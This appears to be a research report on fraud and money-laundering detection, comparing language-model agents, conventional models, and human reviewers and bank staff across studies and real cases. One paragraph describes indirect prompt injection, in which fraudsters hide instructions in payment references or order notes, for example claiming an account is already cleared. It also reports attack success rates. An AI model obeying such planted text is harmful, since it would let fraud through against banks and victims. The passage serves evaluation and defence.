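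On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a threshold to the model's score was right 71.7% of the time. The agent could see that score, so it could have matched the model by following it. Instead, its departures from the model's answer introduced about seven more errors than they corrected for every 100 cases. The agent gave a coherent explanation for each mistaken departure, so a reviewer who judged it by the quality of its reasoning would have had little warning of the errors.

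Sharma's transactions came from PaySim, a simulator of mobile payments, and simulated fraud can differ from real fraud. When the data included the sender's balances, the conventional model was almost perfect, because the simulator's arithmetic revealed which transactions were fraudulent. Sharma removed that clue, but the data may contain others that suit a statistical model better than a language model. The finding needs repeating on real cases before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

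### Adding evidence to the language model

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared several ways of deciding which money-laundering alerts to escalate. In one, a language model worked from a summary of the alert and some of its transactions. In another, software first retrieved relevant policies, customer details and similar past cases, which the model had to cite. The full system added a check that changed a key fact, such as the presence of a risky counterparty, to see whether the recommendation changed as it should.

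The table shows the published precision (the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious) and recall (the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalated) as numbers of alerts. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Method | Found, out of 100 suspicious alerts | Innocent alerts escalated along the way | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
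| Simple rules | 78 | 355 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 | 0.41 |
| Conventional model (decision trees) | 66 | 91 | 0.51 |
| Conventional model (account networks) | 71 | 83 | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieval | 73 | 76 | 0.59 |
| Full system | 75 | 67 | 0.62 |

The language model alone did worse than both conventional models, finding fewer suspicious alerts and escalating more innocent ones. In addition, 38% of its citations referred to evidence that didn't exist. That fell to 4% with retrieval and 2% with the full system.

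The last two rows don't compare language models with conventional ones on equal terms. The retrieved evidence could include scores from the bank's existing detection systems, and the full system's check could use a small conventional model trained on past outcomes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from conventional scoring. The lead over the better conventional model is also small, the data is synthetic, and Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used. The large improvement from retrieval is more believable than the final ranking, since a model without access to the customer's history has little chance of detecting what is unusual for that customer.

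The language model has a much smaller role in the money-mule system at OCBC, a Singaporean bank. A conventional model with about 280 features chooses the accounts, and the language model only turns the score and the ten most influential features into text for the analysts. The rise in confirmed alerts that Zhang and colleagues report therefore can't be attributed to the language model.

The model's text was useful in other ways. The analysts said it drew their attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor and helped them pick out accounts with suspicious behaviour but little money moving through them yet. They could watch such accounts for a few weeks, and bad transactions often followed.

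### Following stolen money through 24 real cases

All the models so far are either unnamed or no longer the latest. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, mostly thefts. Each case starts from a known crime, and the model must work out where the money went, using 5 million transfers recorded on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

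In the case of Vulcan Forged, a gaming company, the agent began with nine known transfers and traced the money from account to account. When the thief swapped one currency for another, the agent examined the other transfers in the same transaction to confirm the exchange, then followed the new currency. It submitted 712 transfers, all correct, including 703 it hadn't been given. It missed about a third of the 1,090 transfers in the answer key, leaving some out because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection.

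The agent found an average of 60% of the laundering transfers across the 24 cases, and an average of 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct. But these averages give equal weight to a case with 20 laundering transfers and one with 430,000. The agent found less than 2% of the transfers in the three largest cases (Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit), which contain 98% of the laundering transfers in the benchmark. Over all the cases combined, the agent found about 1.7% of the laundering transfers.

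The pooled figure is a strict measure of the agent's performance, since an investigator might not need all 430,000 transfers to learn where the money ended up. The limit of 50 rounds of queries doesn't fully explain the agent's poor result, because it stopped after 34 rounds on Upbit, the case with the most laundering transfers.

Some of the agent's apparent successes and failures are questionable. In a case labelled ATO, it found every laundering transfer, but only by submitting 333 of the 334 transfers in the file, of which only 51 were relevant. In the Lendf.Me case, it left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money.

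Fu and colleagues also ran three slightly older OpenAI models on Bybit. These models found about as many relevant transfers as Astra or fewer, but included less than 5% of them in their final answers, whereas Astra included 52% of those it found. Astra also used the most computing, averaging 4.9 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) per attempt.

### What do the evaluations leave out?

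None of these investigation studies compared an agent with professional analysts on the same cases. In AMLBench, for example, an agent found 65% of the transfers in the Vulcan Forged case, but the benchmark doesn't show what share a human investigator would have found or how long they would have taken.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* covers 18 works on language models in fraud and investigation. Counting generously, only three include any evidence from human reviewers or users. None reports how much time or money each decision takes, or tests calibration, which is whether cases given an 80% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent about 80% of the time. Without that test, a bank can't sensibly choose the score at which an AI agent may act alone.

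The review's count stops in May 2026, and its single author searched less thoroughly for papers on cost and speed in fraud than for similar papers on content moderation. Newer work adds a little data. At OCBC, the chosen language model took 5.7 seconds to write up an alert, and the slowest candidate took 40 seconds. AMLBench reports the number of tokens used, but not their cost or how long the investigations took.

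Tests against deliberate attack are also usually missing, and language models have a weakness that conventional fraud models don't share. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, a fraudster hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a payment reference or a note on an order, perhaps telling it that the bank has already cleared the account. In a public competition that the review describes, all 13 leading models were vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Even at 0.5%, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. The competition wasn't about fraud, so the rates for a bank's agent could be higher or lower. None of the 18 fraud works includes a realistic test that combines several kinds of attack.

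### Banks are already using agents

Britain's Starling Bank has gone further than FIS's customers. Its AI agent investigates a money-laundering alert, writes the record and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). The bank has not disclosed how much people review those decisions, how many alerts the agent handles or how often it raises a false alarm.

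The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined Starling nearly £29 million in 2024 after its checks failed to keep pace with its growth, so Starling has good reason to want stronger controls. Speed alone won't show whether the controls are stronger, because an agent could clear a backlog just as quickly by wrongly closing alerts.

Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer describes a more limited role, in which staff still make all the judgements, in a McKinsey report covered by The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey, a consultancy with an interest in selling such projects, says banks have cut human processing time by more than 40%, and that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when marked against a checklist. A complete report can still have the wrong conclusion, just as Sharma's agent gave coherent explanations for conclusions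 that were wrong.

A bank could test its agent fairly cheaply by having analysts reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts the agent had closed, without seeing its verdicts. The bank would then publish how often the analysts disagreed with the agent and which of them later evidence showed to be right.

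## When does a reviewer correct the machine, and when does review repeat its errors?

Two arrangements that an organisation could truthfully call human review can leave very different numbers of honest people accused. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people for fraud and 850 of them are honest, the same proportion that the merchant's analysts saw in their review band. If a reviewer judges every case independently and clears 80% of the honest people, 170 honest people remain accused. If the reviewer accepts half the flags unread and reviews the rest just as carefully, 510 remain accused, 425 because nobody read their cases and 85 because the reviewer read their cases and got them wrong.

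A reviewer who reads every case will also clear some of the 150 fraudsters by mistake. If reviewers wrongly clear 20% of the fraudsters whose cases they read, this reviewer lets 30 go, while one who skips half the cases lets 15 go. Reading every case therefore spares another 340 honest people but misses another 15 fraudsters.

Even a reviewer who reads every case can repeat the machine's errors. Suppose a single faulty rule produced 500 of the 850 wrong flags, and the reviewer's manual contains the same rule. The reviewer will confirm all 500, clear 80% of the other 350, and leave 570 honest people accused. A reviewer who skipped half the cases but didn't share the faulty rule would leave fewer people accused. Giving the first reviewer more time wouldn't help.

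### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four requirements for anyone overseeing an automated system: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Applied to fraud review, these mean that the reviewer should have information the model lacks, or at least make different mistakes from the same facts. Reviewers need time to examine the case and authority to overrule the model. They also need to find out how their decisions turned out, or they can't learn which of their hunches to trust.

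Disagreeing with a model has no value in itself. A model that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrules it in 100 cases picked at random will correct about 10 errors and create about 90. To break even, the reviewer must be right in half of the overrides, which is five times the rate expected by chance.

That threshold moves when the two kinds of error have different costs. At the merchant, a missed $100 fraud cost an estimated $300 and a wrongly refused $100 order cost $80. An analyst who releases an order the model would refuse must therefore be right at least 79% of the time (300/380) to save money. An analyst who stops an order the model would approve needs to be right only 21% of the time.

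### Michigan's 62,784 fraud findings

The largest comparison of fraud decisions made with and without staff comes from a scandal at Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a case, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case using logic trees (fixed chains of if-then rules), issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money, sometimes from tax refunds and wages. Staff could take over any of these stages except the questionnaire. According to an appeals court ruling published by FindLaw, claimants who didn't return the questionnaire, or who picked certain multiple-choice answers, received a finding of fraud.

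The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later rechecked the old ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for every unappealed finding from the period.

| Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
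| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

A higher and better-known figure, 93%, comes from an earlier stage of the same exercise, when the agency had rechecked 22,427 automatic findings and overturned 20,965 of them (Associated Press, 2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had released the numbers in December 2016. The 93% covers only this first batch of automatic findings, although the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* applied it to the state's fraud findings in general. If that batch is part of the 40,195, the agency later reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings, which would bring the combined rate down to 85%.

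Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes claimants who lost wages, homes and the ability to sign a lease because of the wrong findings. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

### Did the investigators make the difference?

Findings reviewed by an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those made by computer alone. But the cases were not assigned at random. The computer-only group could include people who had failed to return a questionnaire, and a finding based on a missing reply is likely to prove wrong when someone checks it. Investigators may also have received the cases with better evidence. Or they may have received the harder cases, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of their review.

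The recheck also covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so it left out wrongly flagged claimants whom investigators had cleared. Suppose the investigators had received the same mix as the computer-only group, with 850 bad findings and 150 sound ones in every 1,000, and had kept all the sound ones. For 44% of the remaining findings to be bad, they would have had to clear 732 of the 850 bad ones, or 86%, leaving 118.

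That would have been excellent work, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons the agency gave for its reversals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 rechecked cases that had some staff involvement. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72% of those reversals the original finding rested on averaging the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

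Someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job, and then claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaging spreads this over 13 weeks at $500 each, so the claimant appears to have hidden eight weeks of earnings. Staff who accepted averaging would have reached the same wrong answer as the software, however carefully they read the file. This cause accounts for about a third of all the staffed cases rechecked by then. Without it, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

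The agency also reversed findings against claimants who may have done something wrong. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't. In its August summary, the agency reported that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. So the 85% measures how often the computer was wrong to allege fraud. The software was better at detecting possible overpayments than at establishing intent, which is hard to determine from a multiple-choice form.

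It is also uncertain which cases belong in which group. In May 2017 the agency counted just over 20,000 automatic cases and about 28,000 with staff involvement, but by August the counts were 40,195 and 22,589, and the agency didn't explain the change. The automatic cases still have the higher reversal rate, 93% against 57%, if only the first 22,427 cases are counted as automatic and all the others as having staff involvement.

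Staff probably prevented some wrong accusations, but how many is unknown. They had one clear advantage over the software, because their cases included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). But they worked under the same rules as the software, and a lawyer for the claimants told the Metro Times that many of the system's abusive standards continued after people took over the decisions. The lawyer was not a neutral source, but the wage-averaging figures show how that could happen.

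### Amsterdam tries to outdo its caseworkers

Whereas Michigan had crude software with staff as the safeguard, Amsterdam set out to build a careful model, Smart Check, that would do better than its staff. Caseworkers there check each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among those it sent.

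Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings staff can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from the judgements of the organisation it was supposed to improve on. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit based on the city's code and data, warns that any bias in those judgements could pass into the model.

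In early tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to flag an innocent applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the model's nationality bias. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

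The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (published accounts differ on the months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

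The model failed partly because its training data greatly overstated how often people deserve investigation. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If the model's scores were accurate for a half-and-half mix, an application at the threshold of 0.56 would have a 56% chance of deserving investigation in that mix, but only about a 9% chance if the true rate were 7%. The true rate may differ, since the 7% is what caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports thought a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags.

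The reversed bias is harder to interpret. If the 1,600 applicants were split evenly by sex and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Chance would be a weaker explanation if the model wrongly flagged a higher share of applicants.

The meaning of "no better than caseworkers" is also unclear. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own public entry for the system, better supports the second account because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If so, the model was compared with caseworkers'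 past record on different applications. In a fair comparison, caseworkers would have screened the same applications without seeing the model's labels.

Smart Check had more human review than most systems. After a flag, one employee checked whether an investigation was justified, another carried it out, and a third made the final decision. The city also wrote instructions and ran training to counter automation bias. None of the three accounts gives the share of flags that the first employee dismissed, which would show whether these measures worked.

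In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

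### Are two judges better than the better one?

Neither the city nor the state ran a controlled experiment, but many researchers have. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

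People with AI did considerably better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger ($g = -0.27$) on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as fraud analysts do.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One research team in the sample tested both situations with the same set-up. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people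 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

A fraud team therefore needs to know how well the model performs without reviewers, which the merchant experiments didn't report. If a bank improves its model, reviewers who used to improve its decisions may start making them worse, even if they work the same way as before.

The averages need some care. The effects varied greatly between experiments, and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of the variation. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a little biased against the combination of person and machine, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the machine in advance, and their average effect was positive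 but far too uncertain to rely on.

Explanations and confidence scores made no detectable difference, as with the merchant's analysts. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't report whether people had information that the AI lacked, which may matter more. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such information on professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. On average, seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but seeing contextual information about the case did.

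### Lenders who could move the credit line

Lending offers better evidence than fraud about what happens when professionals are allowed to overrule a model, because lenders eventually see who repays. The comparison is imperfect because most borrowers want to keep their credit, while fraudsters disappear.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit and buy credit scores from Credit2B. Credit2B's model recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, also got a slider to adjust the limit based on their own expertise and private information. The rest saw only the recommendation. Some suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine acting alone.

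The suppliers with the slider deviated further from the recommendations. They moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and over the next two months their late payments fell by 13% more than the control group's. But the improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, for which the model presumably had the least information. Discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with a social media presence.

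Discretion made repayment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have accepted worse repayment on purpose, since their orders grew by 68% more than the control group's. The model estimated credit risk, while the people may have been judging whether a sale was worth that risk. Whether such an override counts as an error depends on which of those assessments the organisation wanted.

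The pattern supports the idea that people help when they know something the model doesn't, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers didn't register their subgroups in advance, and one of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. *Technology is changing lending*, a published response, notes that the largest extra departures from the model involved newer customers, not the long-standing ones a supplier should know best. It suggests the slider may have worked partly by drawing attention to the credit decision. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, and that the model has little history on them.

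People seem much weaker when they judge the same recorded facts as a model. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% more profit and 6.8% fewer defaults than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complicated ones. Liu's study of small-business loans also found that a machine-learning model was far better than loan officers at using recorded information, although the officers drew on unrecorded information too.

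Reviewers may not strictly need new information to correct the model. *Second Opinions* studies LendingClub, an online lender that picked some borrowers at random for human verification. The reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict defaults beyond the model's own predictions, even among borrowers with identical recorded profiles. The study attributes this to people processing the same facts differently, but verification may also have turned up facts missing from the data, in which case new information could explain some of the result.

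### Disagreeing at the right time

A reviewer who thinks very differently from a model may still not improve its decisions. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan evaluators worked with an algorithm under four arrangements, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The combined decisions were better than those of either people or the algorithm alone, unlike the average result in the meta-analysis. Differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement, but they didn't make the disagreement more useful.

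Evaluators made better decisions when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasons, such as highlighted factors that didn't fit together. Lu told ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small set of cases, and that evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too much made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators overruled it, but it helped them choose which cases to overrule. These results are more encouraging about explanations than those of the merchant experiments. However, evaluators benefited from spotting flaws in the explanations, and a fluent summary from a language model might hide that kind of flaw.

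In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what impairs reviewers' judgement in ordinary work at a Chinese small-business lender. The lender's AI recommends whether to lend and on what terms, then a loan officer interviews the applicant and decides. On average, the officers' changes increased profit. The changes added more profit when the officers' notes contained information such as a borrower's business prospects or family support.

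Reviewers added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue. Judging by the size of the estimates, these problems matter at least as much as the extra information. Each measure of information raised profit on the money lent by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, while each measure of personal ties, weak supervision or pressure to meet targets reduced it by about 0.6 to 1 point.

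These are associations. The researchers also had to calculate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, because no loan was made on those terms. They studied only approved loans, so the profit figures omit good borrowers whom an officer turned away against the AI's advice. A fraud team would face the same problem with the payments it refuses.

### Too much deference or too little?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the problems with human review are more complicated than automation bias alone. Its experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), involved 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose between pairs of real people who had earlier taken part in a paid task. The bankers chose whom to lend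 to, and their pay depended on how much that person had chosen to return. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums their chosen candidate had solved.

Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

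The warning did not change how closely participants followed the AI. They were equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory AI, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average participants with the AI earned no more than those without it.

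The AI influenced participants only weakly, but it still passed on its bias. Participants deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

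The overseers in the experiment had little chance of doing better. They had full authority to overrule the AI but no good basis for deciding when to, because they saw the same facts it did, couldn't ask for more, and weren't told how their choices had turned out. In real lending they might know more, but they would also have to satisfy an employer. In follow-up interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for feedback and clearer guidance on when to override.

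Deference may be more of a problem with a model that is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that as an AI improves, the people checking it have less reason to make an effort, so a better AI can produce worse joint decisions. In a pre-registered test of this with 181 professional recruiters, those with the better AI put less effort into the applications. Fraud analysts seem prone to the same lapse wherever most alerts have the same outcome.

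An obvious remedy is to hold reviewers responsible for results. The Chinese lender tried this in July 2024, when it began explicitly judging loan officers on the quality of their loans, including defaults, as well as the quantity. Chen and colleagues found that officers then got more value from what they learned about borrowers, and that personal ties and sales targets did less harm, but that fatigue and distrust of the AI did more.

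## What can staff learn by speaking to the customer?

The simplest way for a reviewer to get information the model lacks is to ask the customer. This is most useful for authorised scams, where the customer is wrong about who will get the money or what it will pay for, because a payment record doesn't show what the customer believes.

ProSight's *Limit elder financial abuse through transaction monitoring and staff training* gives the example of an 85-year-old who withdraws $200 every week and suddenly asks for $2,000. Software can flag the amount as unusual, but the amount doesn't show whether she is helping her granddaughter buy a car or paying a supposed tax on a sweepstakes prize that doesn't exist. Asking her what the money is for may be enough to find out.

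Software can analyse somewhat more than the payment record. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, argue in a foreword to the UK Finance report that the way customers behave while banking can reveal a scam even when the credentials are valid. But at best the bank learns that a customer is acting oddly, and someone still has to find out why.

### When the customer has a cover story

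AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, describes a woman in her sixties who asked for $15,000 in cash at a Fifth Third bank branch in Columbus, Ohio. She said it was to buy her husband a boat, and she turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. India Pitts, the branch manager, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details.

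After 20 minutes the customer began to tell the real story. A caller posing as a county sheriff had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty, and had told her to pay a bond by putting the cash into a cryptocurrency machine. She had left her phone in her car with him still on the line. She was still not fully convinced that it was a scam until officers at the local police station confirmed that there was no warrant.

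In Rhode Island, a caller posing as a criminal investigator told a 76-year-old woman to move about $250,000 out of her investment account and to say that her family was buying property. According to KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors*, her adviser at Fidelity asked for more information about the property, and the plan failed. The caller then sent her to her local bank for $70,000 in cash. The teller alerted the branch manager, who had known the customer for years. The manager talked to her and called the police.

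A coached customer has an answer ready for "what is this for?", but probably not for "what is the address?" or "can I see the contract?", so the adviser in this case didn't have to recognise a lie. Asking whether the customer is sure the payment is genuine is much less useful, because by then the customer usually is sure. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found in research with scam victims that many had questioned the scammer or tried to check the story themselves. The scammers had also coached them on how to get past their bank's warnings.

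Some victims have no cover story because they believe what they are telling the bank. Staff at the same Rhode Island branch let an older woman withdraw $9,000 for a kitchen renovation, and the money went to a scammer instead of a contractor. She would probably have answered questions about her purpose sincerely, so the staff would have had to check the contractor to detect the fraud.

A customer's sincere answers can still contain warning signs. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The company had cold-called them and given them no contract, and the roofers were waiting outside in a van. Branch staff called the police, who arrested two people.

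### The BankSafe study

Individual rescues don't show how often these conversations work, especially when the organisation that trained the staff reports them. The Ohio and Rhode Island branches had used BankSafe, an online course that AARP developed. It takes about an hour and teaches staff to notice warning signs, ask probing questions and slow a transaction down.

In 2018 AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology ran a six-month pilot of the BankSafe training course with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions. They compared employees who took the course with a control group who didn't. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* gives the main results.

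| | Took BankSafe training | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept in customers' accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Average per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Number of employees these figures imply | about 1,040 | about 780 |
| Improvement in test scores | 133% | 33% |

AARP has publicised the result both as 12 times and as 16 times more money saved. The larger figure compares the two groups' total savings, but the trained group had about a third more people, so 12 is the fairer figure.

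Even that may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. That case, if included in the total, makes up 55% of it. Without it, trained employees saved about $385 each, still five and a half times the control group's figure. But if the same customer had met an untrained employee who stopped the payment, the control group would have saved more, about $710 per employee compared with $385.

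The control group's total is also sensitive to a few cases. The average victim had less than $20,000 in the account, so $54,384 could represent only a handful of customers. The number of cases stopped in each group would be a steadier measure than the dollar total.

### Who was in the control group, and what counted as saved?

Gunther (2026), the director of BankSafe, calls the evaluation a "random control study" of nearly 200 institutions in *Safeguarding Main Street*, testimony to the US Congress. Virginia Tech's summary of the findings, the *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, gives the number as 82. The summaries from AARP and Virginia Tech don't explain how employees ended up in one group or the other.

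The method of assignment matters because trained and untrained staff may not have had equal opportunities to save money. If managers gave the training to their keenest staff, or to those who served the most older customers, the trained group would have saved more even without it. If the researchers randomly assigned whole institutions, the comparison would have 82 units rather than 1,816, and one unusual bank could greatly affect the result.

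It is also unclear what counted as money saved. Money that stays in an account is a saving only if a criminal would otherwise have taken it and the customer didn't send it later by another route. Trained employees reported more than four times as many suspected incidents as the others. This could be because the training made them better at recognising exploitation or because it made them more suspicious of everybody.

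Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy surveyed 898 staff at five Irish banks for *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (2019) and found that two-thirds had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer. This figure doesn't show how many of them were right.

A test that includes innocent cases can measure false alarms directly. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse* (2014), Harries, Davies and colleagues randomly assigned 154 health and social care trainees to receive training or not. Both groups then judged 15 scenarios, five of which experts considered abuse and ten harmless. The same design would work for bank staff, although written scenarios can't test whether someone can persuade a frightened customer to talk.

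The BankSafe results also apply more to exploitation by people the victim knows than to scams by strangers. In 70% of the cases where staff saved money, the perpetrator was a family member, and most of the course deals with people the victim knows, according to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*. A teller can ask a pushy relative to wait outside, but it is harder to separate a customer from a stranger coaching them by phone.

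AARP has an interest in the programme's success. Its BankSafe director, Jilenne Gunther, co-wrote the evaluation with Pamela Teaster of Virginia Tech. AARP offers the course for free, but promotes it widely and cites the results when lobbying for new laws. Gunther told Congress that the programme had saved more than $560 million. AARP explains in a footnote to an earlier total that it estimated the savings from self-reported account data and the original study, so these totals shouldn't count as separate evidence that the training works.

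Together, the results make it likely that the training led staff to intervene more often and save more money, but they don't establish how many times more.

### Calling the police from a British branch

Britain's Banking Protocol trains branch staff to spot customers who may be victims and to alert the police while the customer is still there. UK Finance reports that in 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests and prevented losses of £58.8 million. The prevented losses average about £4,900 per call and equal about a tenth of what British victims lost to authorised scams that year.

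On average, the calls used to prevent more fraud and lead to more arrests. FF News' *Banking Protocol Prevents £25M in Fraud and Leads to 197 Arrests* reported an average of £6,720 prevented per call over the first 3,682 calls, with one arrest for every 19 calls. In 2025 there was one arrest for every 88. Staff may now be helping more victims whose scammers are too far away to be arrested at the branch. They may also be calling the police about more customers who aren't victims. The totals don't separate real scams from false alarms, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

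The totals also don't show what would have happened without the scheme. A good teller might have talked some of these customers out of paying without involving the police, and others may have gone home and paid through the app.

A branch scheme can't directly help someone who pays from a phone. Which?'s *Bank anti fraud protections to cover telephone and online banking* (2020) describes a plan to ask customers with suspicious online payments to ring the bank or visit a branch, where staff could question them and alert the police if necessary.

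### Is a call better than a warning on the screen?

Warnings cost almost nothing to display, but many customers ignore them. In a survey commissioned by an anti-fraud company, only 33% of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying (Finextra, *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*).

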